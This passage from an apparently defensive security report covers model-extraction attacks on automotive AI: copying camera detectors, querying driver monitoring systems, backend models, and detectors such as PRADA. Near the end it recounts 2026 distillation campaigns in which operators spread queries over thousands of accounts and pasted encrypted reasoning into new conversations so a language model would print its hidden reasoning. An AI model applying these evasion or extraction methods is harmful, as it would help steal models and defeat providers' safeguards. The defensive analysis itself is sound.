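Engineers at an Indian subsidiary of Bosch, a major automotive supplier, copied two models that process camera images. They describe both in a short conference paper, *Emerging AI Security Threats for Autonomous Cars* (Lekkala, Motwani and colleagues, 2021). They were also developing AIShield, a commercial product that defends models against extraction, so they had an interest in showing that the threat is real.

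The first was a pedestrian detector, which draws a box around each person in a picture. The score was intersection over union, the area that the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The original scored 96.1%, and a copy trained only on synthetic inputs scored 85.7%. For a predicted box that is the right size but shifted sideways, 96.1% corresponds to a shift of 2% of the box's width and 85.7% to a shift of about 8%, so the copy is clearly worse but still finds the person.

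The engineers then used the copy to prepare an attack on the original. They calculated pixel noise from the copy and added it to pictures shown to the original. Noise of 7% was enough to fool the original, only slightly more than the 5% needed when they calculated the noise from the original itself.

The original traffic-sign model was trained on GTSRB, a public German collection with 43 kinds of sign, and reached 97% accuracy. A copy trained on the original's answers to pictures of random square blobs reached 91.69%. A second copy, whose queries also included noisy versions of 3% of the images in the original dataset, reached 94.47%. The figures for the copies are top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right sign is among the model's five best guesses. That is a lenient measure for a car, which has to act on one speed limit. It's unclear whether the original's 97% is also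 a top-5 figure. If it isn't, the copies could be much further behind the original than they look.

Lekkala and colleagues don't give the number of queries for either attack, and they remark that an attacker with physical access can use large amounts of data at no cost. They don't identify the pedestrian model's architecture or training data, define what counted as fooling it, or measure fidelity. The case studies show that such copying is possible in a laboratory, but they can't support an estimate of what it would cost.

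*PRADA* (2018), a paper on detecting extraction attacks, gives more detail on traffic signs. The target model was also trained on GTSRB and had 95% accuracy. When the attacker queried it with 50 real photographs of each kind of sign (2,150 queries in total), the substitute's agreement with the target reached only 47%, on a measure that gives rare signs the same weight as common ones. Giving the attacker confidence scores instead of hard labels raised agreement by at most three percentage points.

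Even so, a poor copy was enough to mount attacks on the target. With just five photographs per sign, the copy's predictions matched the target's only about 18% of the time, yet 91% of the altered pictures made with the copy also caused the target to misclassify the sign. Causing the target to output a specific wrong sign was much harder, with a success rate of about 25% using 50 photographs per sign and hard labels, and 35% using confidence scores instead of hard labels. The permitted changes to the pictures were fairly large, so these rates probably overstate how often an inconspicuous sticker would work. They are still a reason not to treat low fidelity as proof that a model is safe from reconnaissance.

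### Detectors trained on street scenes

In *MEAOD*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) report the most informative experiment on a camera model. They trained object detectors on nuImages, a public dataset of driving pictures, to find ten categories of object, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic cones. The attacker had unlabelled pictures from BDD100k, another public driving dataset, and could send 10,000 queries. For each query, the target returned a box, a category and a confidence score for every object it detected.

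Li and colleagues chose 6,000 of the attack's pictures by active learning, selecting those in which the substitute gave two categories similar scores or proposed several boxes for one object that didn't line up. The other 4,000 came from web searches for objects that were rare in the attacker's collection. Before training the substitute on the target's outputs, they also corrected them by discarding doubtful detections and adding objects that the substitute found consistently when they resized the picture.

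They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least 50%.

| Target | Target's mAP | Substitute | Copy's mAP, random pictures | Copy's mAP, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.719 | YOLOv5 | 0.505 | 0.579 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.719 | YOLOv7 | 0.439 | 0.543 |
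| YOLOv7 | 0.794 | YOLOv7 | 0.439 | 0.554 |
| YOLOv7 | 0.794 | YOLOv5 | 0.486 | 0.576 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.742 | YOLOv5 | 0.481 | 0.552 |
| Fast R-CNN | 0.615 | YOLOv5 | 0.412 | 0.523 |

The copies reached between 70% and 85% of their target's score. The 85% was for the copy of Fast R-CNN, the weakest target, and that copy itself scored lower than most of the others. Knowing the target's architecture made little difference, as Oliynyk and colleagues also found with image classifiers. For example, the best copy of the YOLOv7 detector was a YOLOv5 model. Training a copy took about 28 hours on two graphics cards, compared with 80 to 127 hours for the originals. With more queries, up to 25,000, the copies levelled off at about 86% of the target's score.

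Li and colleagues compared each model's detections with the correct answers and not with each other, so these percentages don't measure fidelity. The attack also corrects the target's mistakes, which makes it better suited to theft than to reconnaissance. The bigger gap is that the experiment has no baseline detector trained without queries, so it doesn't show how much querying the target helped. An attacker could train such a detector on BDD100k, which comes with labels for many of the same objects.

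Li and colleagues also note that detectors typically return nothing for a picture unlike their training data. The unrelated photographs that work against image classifiers are therefore of little use, and the attacker needs realistic street scenes. They describe one earlier attack on detectors, *Imitated Detectors* (2022), which used a few real samples and generated the rest with a text-to-image model. They did not run it for comparison because its code wasn't public. They think its generated pictures lack realistic backgrounds, which limits the attack most on real-world scenes.

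### Planners, driving policies and gaze models

Some claims about other parts of the driving software go beyond the published evidence. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, write that attackers can reconstruct path-planning models as well as object detectors from their inputs and outputs. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, include extraction among eight types of attack on a car's vision system. But searches found no extraction experiments on planners, end-to-end driving models (which turn camera pictures directly into driving commands), or newer models that combine vision, language and action.

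The nearest relevant work concerns control policies in general. A policy is a model that chooses an action in each situation, and an attacker can copy it by observing and imitating its actions. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) combines this imitation with a classifier that predicts which family of training algorithms produced the target. Its demonstrations include balancing a pole on a moving cart, a task with only a few measurements and two possible actions. Driving in traffic is more complex, so success on the cart task is weak evidence that a driving policy could be copied.

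The security research on gaze estimation that the search found is about manipulating models, not copying them. *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2021) shows that small changes to a picture can shift the estimated gaze direction. *SecureGaze* (2025) deals with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training to make a model give a chosen wrong answer. The paper tests seven backdoor defences adapted from image classification and finds all of them ineffective for gaze models. Although this result concerns backdoors, it is a reason not to assume that an extraction defence tested on classifiers will also protect a gaze model.

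### What can be inferred about driver monitoring

The lack of published attacks on DMS models isn't evidence that they resist copying. Suppliers may have tested such attacks privately, and outside researchers would need a car or a DMS unit and a way to feed it images.

Based on the experiments on detectors, an attacker who could feed pictures to a DMS network and read its full output could probably copy it. Monitoring one seat from a fixed camera is a narrower task than finding ten kinds of object in a street. But gaze angles have to be accurate to a few degrees to be useful, and nobody has published how many queries it would take to copy a model to that accuracy. The attacker would also need suitable pictures, because the later stages of a DMS have nothing to work on if it finds no face. Random photographs would probably be as useless as they are against street-scene detectors.

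A car owner normally can't feed images directly to the model or see its full output. In all the camera experiments above, the attacker submitted digital images and received answers directly from the model. TaskMaster is the only one of these attacks that worked from the effects of an output the attacker couldn't see, as an attack based on a DMS warning light would have to. But the TaskMaster attacker had only 13 numbers to find, knew the filter's equations, and saw a continuous stream of driving commands. A DMS network may have millions of weights, and its warning light is only on or off. TaskMaster's success therefore doesn't show that anyone could copy a DMS from its warnings.

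The traffic-sign results suggest that a substitute model far too inaccurate to sell can still be useful for reconnaissance, by helping an attacker fool the original. It is unknown whether this applies to a driver monitoring system (DMS), because the attacker would have to reproduce the altered pixels with a physical object, such as patterned glasses, that works under infrared light.

Suppliers can best answer these questions. They can feed recorded cabin images directly into their own gaze network, train a substitute on the angles it returns, and then repeat the attack using only the warnings instead of the angles.

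## How could someone query a driver monitoring system in a car they own?

A DMS supplier can't make users register, count their queries or cut off anyone who sends too many, as a company that offers a model online can, because the DMS model runs offline in a product that anyone can buy. The owner can probe it for months, take the dashboard apart, disconnect the antenna and buy another unit if something breaks. A security lead should therefore assume that an attacker has unlimited time, and work out which inputs the attacker can give the model and which outputs the attacker can see.

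### Who might try it

The table gives reasonable starting assumptions for a threat model. Actual access depends on the product.

| Attacker | Starts with | Can feed in | Can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival supplier | Several cars, spare units, a laboratory | Drivers, pictures held up to the camera, injected recordings | Warnings and network messages; internal scores after breaking into the ECU |
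| Car maker that buys the DMS | Samples, interface documents, the supplier's support | Whatever the samples accept, possibly recordings | All documented outputs, and any development outputs left in the samples |
| Researcher | One car or unit | The same as a rival, on a smaller budget | The same as a rival, with more patience than money |
| Tuner | Customers' cars, diagnostic tools | A driver, altered network messages | Warnings, network messages |
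| Workshop | Customers' cars for a few hours, authorised diagnostic access | A driver | Warnings, fault codes, any live values the tool displays |

Tuners and workshops have little use for a copy of the model, though a rival might want a workshop's diagnostic login. The car maker is the hardest for the supplier to guard against. The annex to the European Commission's distraction-warning rules requires a car maker seeking vehicle approval to give the authorities a list of the system's inputs and explain how each measure of distraction works. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) also requires a technical dossier at least two months before testing. The car maker needs the supplier's help to write both, so the supplier can't withhold this information from it. The supplier can still control the contract and the outputs that its samples expose.

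### Getting pictures in

The simplest way to query the system is to have a person sit in the driver's seat, which needs no tampering. However, the distraction warning only has to work above 20 km/h, and it may take up to a minute to calibrate first. An attacker doesn't need a public road, since the official approval tests may also use a simulated speed.

Someone could also hold photographs, a screen or a dummy head in front of the camera. Electrek mentions a video in which a hacker tried to trick Tesla's monitoring with pictures. An infrared camera makes this harder, because an ordinary screen emits mostly visible light and may look blank to the camera.

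The fastest method is to bypass the lens and send recorded images straight to the ECU. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (Peri and Wool, 2024) describes a tool that does this on the link between a forward-facing camera and a driver-assistance computer. The tool could pause the real video and send whole fake frames, or insert a stop sign into part of a frame by sending the altered data before the camera's own data arrived. An object detector then recognised the sign. The test car was a Kia Niro with an added camera and a PC running experimental software, so the result shows that injection can work when the receiver doesn't check where images come from, but not that any production driver monitoring system would accept them.

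### Four places to observe the answers

| Observation point | What an answer reveals | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Whether the system judged the driver distracted for long enough | A seat in the car |
| Vehicle network | Driver state, often before any warning, plus any other signals the DMS sends | A connection to the wiring, and time to work out what each message means |
| Diagnostic or development interface | Faults and status; on a poorly locked unit, live gaze angles | A diagnostic tool and login, or an engineer's credentials |
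| Internal scores | A confidence score for each driver state in each frame | Control of the ECU's software or memory |

The warning is the output that reveals the least about the model. At 30 frames a second, a 3.5-second look at the floor fills 105 frames, and a single warning doesn't show how the model judged any one of them. If no warning comes, the attacker can't tell whether the model misread the driver's gaze throughout or only long enough to restart the timer. Under the EU annex, very brief changes of gaze must not restart the timer, but the car maker chooses the cutoff, which must be at least 50 milliseconds.

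Network messages can provide faster and more detailed answers than the driver warning. Many ECUs exchange short messages over a shared cable called a CAN bus, and *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025) describes attackers who record this traffic after gaining physical or remote access. An owner already has physical access and, like the wiretapper in the TaskMaster experiments, only has to listen. Euro NCAP wants emergency braking to become more sensitive within one second of the driver looking away. If the DMS reports over the network that the driver is looking away, the owner gets an answer after about a second, well before the warning. With another second to look back, that makes 1,800 answers an hour.

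Diagnostic interfaces vary more. A workshop needs fault codes and a way to calibrate a replacement camera. During development, the supplier's engineers need live gaze angles and perhaps the camera image, and the function that provides this data can remain in production cars, protected by a weak password.

An outsider has already read internal scores from a production car. In October 2020 a Tesla hacker known as "green" listed 13 states that the Model 3's cabin camera software tried to detect, including closed eyes, phone use and two states involving sunglasses, according to Engadget's *Tesla camera hack shows how your EV might monitor driving habits*. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla developing driver monitoring software that uses neural nets* reported that each behaviour had a probability attached. At the time, Tesla checked drivers' attention through the steering wheel, so the scores existed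 before drivers saw any warning based on them. Cantu (2021), in *Check Out How Tesla's In-Cabin Camera Analyses Your Face*, described later videos that showed the driver's face next to the system's analysis. Green said the data came "straight from the autopilot computer".

None of these reports describes an attempt to train a substitute model, but a recording that pairs each picture with the model's scores is the data needed to train one. Anyone with this much access should also be able to look for the model file, so reading scores is mainly useful when the ECU protects the weights but leaves the results in ordinary memory.

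### How many answers an hour

Take an illustrative attacker who sees only the warning and needs 5 seconds for each probe, to look down and then back at the road. That gives

$$\frac{3600}{5}=720$$

yes-or-no answers an hour. An attacker who can read a gaze stream at 30 frames a second gets

$$30\times 3600=108{,}000$$

answers an hour, and each contains two angles.

Five seconds is an optimistic estimate for one probe. If the system takes the full 3.5 seconds the annex allows before warning the driver, 1.5 seconds remain to look back. The annex's longer limits for difficult conditions and lower speeds leave no time, though a system may warn sooner than any of these limits. The published test procedures allow more time for the driver to be attentive between looks.

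| Method | Seconds per answer | Answers an hour | Time for 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative 5-second probe | 5 | 720 | 14 hours |
| Euro NCAP timing: 4 s attentive, 3–4 s looking away | 7–8 | 450–514 | 19–22 hours |
| EU approval timing: 15 s attentive, 3.5 s looking away | 18.5 | 195 | 51 hours |
| Gaze stream at 30 frames a second | 0.033 | 108,000 | 6 minutes |

The 15 seconds are a rule for testers, and a given system may need less. Closing the eyes triggers a response faster than looking down. Euro NCAP expects a microsleep warning after 1 to 2 seconds, so even with 4 attentive seconds before each attempt, an attacker gets 600 to 720 responses an hour.

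At any of these rates, someone could collect 10,000 answers within two weeks of ordinary working days. That many hard labels gave 91% fidelity in the most favourable CIFAR-10 experiment, but there each label described a single picture. A yes or no contains at most one bit, so 720 of them hold at most 90 bytes. Filming the dashboard adds a little information, because the timing of the warning shows roughly when the system decided that the gaze had dropped. These answers are a poor basis for training a gaze network, but they are enough to find out whether a certain pair of glasses suppresses the warning, since 30 probes take two and a half minutes.

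### Why neighbouring frames add so little

The 108,000 gaze answers are also less useful than their number suggests. Frames at this rate are 33 milliseconds apart, and a face barely changes in that time. Euro NCAP allows its test drivers at most 0.16 seconds to move their eyes to a new target and 0.48 seconds to turn their head, or about 5 and 14 frames. They then hold the gaze for seconds. In a 5-second probe of 150 frames, more than 100 show the driver keeping still, and the model returns nearly the same angles for all of them. These repeated frames help average out camera noise but add almost no new information for training a substitute.

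An attacker who can read the gaze stream doesn't need to wait for warnings and can ask the driver to follow a moving dot. If the dot moves 10 degrees a second, the gaze changes by a third of a degree between frames. Keeping every third frame gives steps of one degree and 36,000 useful readings an hour, though all of them show one face in one light. The model is valuable because it works on many faces, so the attacker needs more people. Fifty volunteers at ten minutes each would take a little over eight hours and produce 900,000 frames. Recruiting them, and varying their glasses and the lighting, would probably be more work than recording the readings.

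Injected recordings remove this limit, because each frame could in principle show a different person. But a DMS that tracks the face over time may smooth its output or lose the face when the picture changes abruptly, so the attacker might have to show each picture for several frames. Ten frames per picture would still allow 10,800 different pictures an hour. The link between camera and ECU therefore deserves at least as much protection as the outputs.

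### The closed-loop rule

EU law prevents an attacker from querying a driver monitoring system remotely through a car maker's phone app or online service. Under Article 6(3) of Regulation 2019/2144, drowsiness and distraction warning systems may not continuously record or keep any data beyond what they need within a "closed-loop system". They must delete the data immediately after processing and never make it available to third parties, so a car maker can't offer a service that gives outsiders a driver's gaze angles. Elsewhere, the limits on sharing data can be looser. According to release notes quoted by InsideEVs, Tesla's cabin camera data stays in the car "unless data sharing is enabled".

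The EU's Data Act gives owners access to data from their connected products, but it doesn't seem to cover the detailed outputs of a driver monitoring system. The European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025) lists raw camera images and raw CAN messages as data that owners can request. It excludes data that the car processes internally and deletes immediately, and it treats most driver-assistance results, such as object classifications, as derived information outside the Act. The guidance doesn't mention driver monitoring, but by the same reasoning gaze angles and confidence scores would probably be excluded too. It is less clear whether the Act covers a driver state sent over the CAN bus, because that is a derived result inside a raw message. The guidance isn't binding, so a supplier should get legal advice before relying on it.

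The closed-loop rule applies to the system's designer and does not stop an owner from reading data in the moment before the ECU deletes it.

It also makes probing harder to detect. An online service can keep every query and search the records for suspicious patterns, but a car maker can't collect cabin pictures or gaze histories for that purpose. The annex also requires the distraction warning to work without identifying anyone. Comparing faces to notice fifty different drivers in one day could come close to what this forbids. Recording that the camera failed an authentication check seems much safer, because it involves no data about the driver. Counting warnings per hour falls somewhere in between. Neither Article 6(3) nor the annex mentions security logging, so the supplier and car maker should agree on what they may keep and write down why.

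### Defences, and how an owner gets past them

The easiest defence is for the DMS to send only the driver state that other ECUs need. The supplier should remove gaze angles, landmarks and scores from production software rather than leave them undocumented, because an owner will eventually find them. Peri and Wool describe SecOC, a common automotive scheme that adds authentication to network messages. It helps a receiver reject forgeries, but the contents stay readable unless the designer also encrypts them. A gateway that filters traffic keeps out remote attackers, but an owner can connect to the wires behind it. Once the extra signals are gone, the owner has to work from the driver state alone or break into the ECU.

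**Authenticated diagnostics.** The ECU can require a tool to prove that it holds a secret key before opening a protected function. *What's New in MIPI Security*, from the MIPI Alliance, an industry body that standardises connections inside electronic devices, describes a recent specification that does this for debugging, with encrypted and authenticated sessions that extend to the chip itself.

EU law limits how far car makers can lock people out, though. In October 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Fiat's parent company in Italy, which had made independent workshops register, log in to a designated server and pay for a subscription. The company had defended these conditions as necessary for cybersecurity, according to Loyens & Loeff's *European Court of Justice rules on access to vehicle data*. Morgan Lewis' *European Court of Justice facilitates access to vehicle data* (2023)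 explains that the judgment covers both reading and writing through the diagnostic port. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026) changed the rules when it took effect on 23 June 2026. Car makers may now impose proportionate access restrictions but have to justify them, according to the garage equipment association EGEA (2026). Noerr's *Delegated Regulation sets out new guidelines for secure gateways* predicts that future disputes will be about whether a particular security plan stays within narrow legal limits.

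The sensible response is to separate workshop access from engineering access. Workshops get fault codes and calibration, and only the supplier's engineers get live gaze data, with a different key for each unit. An owner can borrow or buy workshop access, but would have to steal an engineer's credentials or attack the chip to get the gaze data.

**Camera authentication.** The ECU can reject injected recordings if the camera proves its identity and protects each picture against changes. The MIPI standards for camera links support both, with optional encryption, and an extension released in December 2025 also protects the commands sent to the camera. Encryption also stops the owner from recording the exact pictures that the model receives. The owner can put a second infrared camera next to the first, but it will see the face from a slightly different angle.

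Signing the camera's frames forces the attacker to go back to putting people, printed photos and dummy heads in front of the lens, which is much slower than injecting images. The signature only proves that a frame came from the genuine camera, so a frame that shows a printed photo will still be signed. The attacker may also try to extract the camera's key or feed signals into the image sensor itself, but both take specialist equipment.

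**Plausibility checks.** The ECU can also test whether the video looks genuine. Peri and Wool first tried passive checks on frame numbers, timestamps, colours and movement, but found that slightly more sophisticated attackers could easily evade them. In their active check, which worked much better, the ECU randomly changes the width of each frame by a few pixels and confirms that the next frame has the requested width. Their best attack against this check had a 0.2% chance of showing a fake stop sign for 0.2 seconds, while stopping the car takes about 2.5 seconds.

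Those results assume an attacker without physical access, who can't read the commands sent to the camera or alter the current frame in time. An owner has physical access and can replace the camera with a device that receives each width command and produces a matching picture. The check is useful against owners only if the link also encrypts and authenticates the commands. For a DMS, a more natural version would flash the infrared lamp in a random pattern and look for that pattern on the driver's face. This should expose a simple replay, but a real face or a dummy head would reflect the pattern correctly.

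The ECU could keep local counts of warnings, failed camera checks and diagnostic sessions. Crude probing would stand out, since hardly any driver triggers hundreds of distraction warnings an hour. But the system can't then stop responding, as an online service would, because the law requires a warning whenever the driver looks down for too long. Counters are better suited to outputs that no driver depends on. For example, the ECU could end a live-data session after a few minutes and require new authorisation from the supplier.

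An owner can stay below a query-count threshold by working slowly or spreading the probes over several units. If the counter sits in ordinary memory, the owner may be able to restore an earlier value, so it needs storage that only lets the count increase. Even with that protection, the system can't alert the car maker until the car reconnects, and the owner in this scenario has disconnected the antenna.

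## How could backend models be queried at scale, and can the queries be detected?

Queries to a backend model go through the company's servers, where the company can log each one, check the sender and withhold the answer. It can do none of this with a DMS in a disconnected car. But an attacker can use software to query a backend model much faster than a driver can test a DMS by looking down and up again.

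### What counts as a query

The most obvious way to query a backend model is to call a service, as when a fleet operator's software names a truck and gets back the probability that its battery will fail within a month. A routine report can also be a query. A car uploads its voltages, temperatures and error codes, and later the driver's app shows a diagnosis, or the car gets an update that a similar car doesn't. An attacker who controls the report and sees the result has an input and its answer, the only kind of data needed to train a substitute model.

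A backend model is much easier to copy if the service accepts measurements directly from the caller. If the caller names only a vehicle and the backend looks up the measurements, the attacker can choose among existing vehicles but can't make up a battery temperature. Update decisions are the least useful answers to an attacker, partly because they may depend on the rollout schedule as well as on the model.

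### Who can send queries

The table describes four routes for a threat model. The details depend on how a company has built its backend.

| Route | What the attacker has | What limits the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen vehicle credentials | Keys or passwords that identify real cars | The number of cars whose credentials the attacker can get |
| Emulated vehicles | Software that imitates a car's communication unit | Valid credentials, unless a flaw lets invented cars enrol |
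| Partner account | A login for a workshop chain, insurer or fleet operator | The partner's quota, often set for thousands of vehicles |
| Insider | Access to the model or its test environment | Internal logging and permissions |

Attackers usually combine emulation with stolen credentials, because the backend won't answer an emulator without a credential. A partner account may be more useful to an attacker, since heavy traffic from it is normal. An insider may be able to run the model in a test environment with no quota or monitoring, where the defences below have no effect. An insider with access to the model file doesn't need to query the model.

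### Vehicle-bound identity

The first defence is to tie every report to one physical car. During production, the car maker puts a private key into a protected chip and stores the matching public key with the vehicle's identification number. When the car connects, the backend sends it a fresh random number, the chip signs it, and the backend checks the signature. The backend also catches copied keys by checking that no car holds two connections at once or reports from places as far apart as Lisbon and Oslo within the same hour.

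Most published experience with identity checks comes from chat services, where opening an account is easy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes stricter checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types most often opened fraudulently, but doesn't report how many fraudulent accounts the checks kept out. A car maker is better placed to check identities because it knows exactly which cars it has built.

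An adaptive attacker can buy communication units from scrapped cars and have their chips sign invented reports without extracting the keys. Vehicle-bound identity still makes the attacker pay for each sender. At an illustrative €100 per used unit, 2,000 units would cost €200,000. The cost per sender falls sharply if one flaw exposes the keys of many cars or lets an attacker enrol cars that don't exist. Protecting enrolment and cancelling the credentials of scrapped cars therefore matter about as much as the chip's security.

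### Quotas, and how spreading defeats them

A quota limits how many answers each identity gets in a given time. If an attack needs $Q$ queries and the attacker has $n$ identities with $q$ answers a day each, it takes

$$T=\frac{Q}{n\,q}\ \text{days}.$$

Take an illustrative attack of 200,000 queries.

| Identities | Queries per identity | Time at 10 a day | Time at 1 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 55 years | 548 years |
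| 100 | 2,000 | 200 days | 5.5 years |
| 2,000 | 100 | 10 days | 100 days |

A quota stops an attacker with a single car but barely slows one with 2,000 identities. Each identity sends one report a day for 100 days, which may be exactly what an ordinary car does. In a fleet of one million cars that report daily, the attack makes up 0.2% of the traffic.

Quotas are still worth having because they force the attacker to pay for identities. They work better when the company sets them according to need. A car's state changes slowly, so the backend can return the same diagnosis until the next day, however many requests the app sends, and the repeats give an attacker no new information. A partner's quota should be based on the number of vehicles it actually manages.

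A quota can't protect a very simple model. Copying the logistic regression on twenty measurements described earlier takes 21 freely chosen queries, and a partner with thousands of vehicles needs a higher limit than that.

### Looking for unusual queries

The next defence looks at what an identity asks. *PRADA*, which gave the traffic-sign results above, proposed an early detector of this kind in 2018. It compares each new query $x_i$ with a stored selection $G$ of the same client's earlier queries that received the same answer, and records the distance to the nearest one:

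$$d_i=\min_{y\in G}\lVert x_i-y\rVert .$$

The researchers expected these distances to roughly follow a bell curve in ordinary use. An attacker who makes synthetic queries by altering earlier ones in fixed steps produces spikes at certain distances. The detector starts testing only once it has recorded more than 100 distances. It removes outliers and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic $W$, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls as the distances depart from a bell curve. It raises an alarm if $W$ is below a chosen threshold.

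On a model that reads handwritten digits, the detector caught all three attacks tested and raised no false alarms. It caught two of them after 120 to 140 queries and the third, a slow way to copy a network, after 5,560. Detection was harder on traffic signs, where the threshold that gave no false alarms missed one of four attacks. A stricter threshold caught all four, three of them within 440 queries, and raised false alarms in 0.1% of cases. That rate excludes legitimate sequences in which a car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches, and on those the stricter threshold produced many false alarms.

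That exception is a problem for a vehicle backend. A healthy car's reports change little from day to day, so a fleet produces the kind of repetitive sequence that the detector handled worst. The supplier would at least have to choose the threshold using real fleet data, and perhaps compare each report with what would be expected from the car's history.

The attacks in these tests were also easy to tell apart from normal use. The first 430 queries against the sign model were real photographs, and the alarms came only after the attacker switched to synthetic ones. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the detector on an attacker who sent only general, natural photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier. The attacker's $W$ values were so close to an honest user's that the two were hard to separate.

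Mei and colleagues' own detector uses the target's internal features, the numbers that the network computes just before choosing a class. It stores the mean and spread of these features for each class in the training data, compares them with the same statistics for an account's most recent queries, and gives suspicious accounts randomly chosen labels. Mei and colleagues report strong protection against several attacks, whether the target returns scores or only hard labels, with little effect on honest users. The method assumes that honest queries resemble the training data more than an attacker's do, and that the attacker has little or no data similar to the training data.

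Both assumptions are doubtful for fault prediction. Cars about to break down send unusual measurements, so a detector of unusual queries may flag the very cars the service is meant to help. A random answer could then tell a driver with a failing battery that nothing is wrong. An attacker can also get realistic query data by recording the reports of a few ordinary cars.

Attackers who know how the detector works can hide an attack among dummy queries, but *PRADA* estimates that this takes three to ten extra queries for every useful one. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because they calculated how far apart the dummy images would need to be without creating them, and simple ways of creating them failed. Spreading the queries across many identities is easier. In the example above, each of the 2,000 identities sends 100 queries, too few for the detector to start testing.

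### False alarms in a fleet of one million

Even a good detector can bury a security team, because nearly all the cars it tests are honest. If $m$ of $N$ identities belong to an attacker, and the detector flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of the honest ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{m\,d}{m\,d+(N-m)\,f}.$$

The table assumes, for illustration, one million identities and a detector that finds 90% of the attacker's.

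| False-alarm rate | Honest cars flagged | Real alarms, 2,000 attack identities | Real alarms, 20 attack identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 15% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 64% | 2% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 95% | 15% |

These numbers are for a single round of tests. With a monthly test and a rate of 0.1%, the team would investigate about 12,000 honest cars a year.

A detector that raised no false alarms in a published test could still raise them daily across a large fleet. *PRADA* reported no false alarms in 1,800 blocks of 50 honest queries to the digit model. If the blocks were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17% per block, at 95% confidence. A million cars that each send one query a day fill 20,000 blocks, which at that rate would produce up to 33 false alarms daily. The real uncertainty is larger because the blocks came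 from only 15 simulated clients.

Raising an alarm only when two checks both flag a car reduces false alarms. If each check flags 1% of legitimate cars and the checks are independent, only 0.01% would trigger both. In practice the checks are rarely independent, because a legitimate car with a replaced ECU may trigger both. Since false alarms will remain, the first response should be mild, such as asking the car to authenticate again, and the backend should keep delivering any diagnosis that affects safety.

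### The 2026 campaigns against language models

The best evidence on spreading queries across many accounts comes from companies that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

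A campaign against OpenAI in July 2026 spread its queries much more thinly across accounts. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the earliest activity dates from 1 July, and that on 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. A per-account quota low enough to catch this would be too low for legitimate customers. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation completely.

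The operators targeted the model's hidden reasoning, which it writes out before an answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, explains that they copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into stored conversations. OpenAI attributes a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson notes that it published no technical evidence for this.

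Also in September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory about copying by Chinese AI companies. The agencies accuse six companies of making millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024. The requests came directly, through cloud providers and through resellers who hide the user's details, and the operators switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. They also checked the quality of the answers to detect tampering by the provider. The agencies advise AI companies to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum use and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one customer would produce. They also recommend that AI companies subtly change the answers they give suspected copiers, and that records be compared across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers.

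All of this comes from the companies that were attacked and from their government, so the attributions deserve some caution. The traffic patterns are better supported, because two companies and the agencies all describe operators who spread their requests across many accounts or access routes to avoid detection.

### Linking accounts

If no single account looks suspicious, the defender has to group accounts that share traits honest users wouldn't share, then apply the quota and the distribution test to the whole group. Anthropic found accounts with identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It also looked for variations of one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability, arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. In the worked example, linking the 2,000 identities, each with 100 queries, would give the defender a single history of 200,000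 queries.

Linking accounts clearly works at scale. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a report in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞. Outsiders can't tell how many campaigns the companies missed.

A vehicle backend would need to use different traits to link identities. Many cars on one mobile network can share an internet address, so a shared address is only weak evidence of a link. Stronger evidence would be a SIM card that moves between vehicle identities, or a group of cars that were all first registered in different countries and now report within the same second each night. One million identities form about 500 billion pairs, so even if two unrelated cars match by chance only once in a billion comparisons, the system would still create about 500 false links.

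An adaptive attacker varies the timing of queries, routes them through different networks and mixes in genuine reports. One check still works because it looks at reports across the whole fleet, regardless of who sent them. Suppose 1,000 of a million daily reports normally fall close to the line between "healthy" and "replace soon". If an attacker sends 2,000 queries a day and aims half of them at that region, the count doubles to 2,000, whereas chance alone would move it by only about 30. A heatwave could have the same effect, so a person has to review the alarm. To avoid the check, the attacker has to slow down or match the fleet's usual mix of reports, which means giving up active learning and wasting most queries on healthy cars.

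### Checking where a query came from

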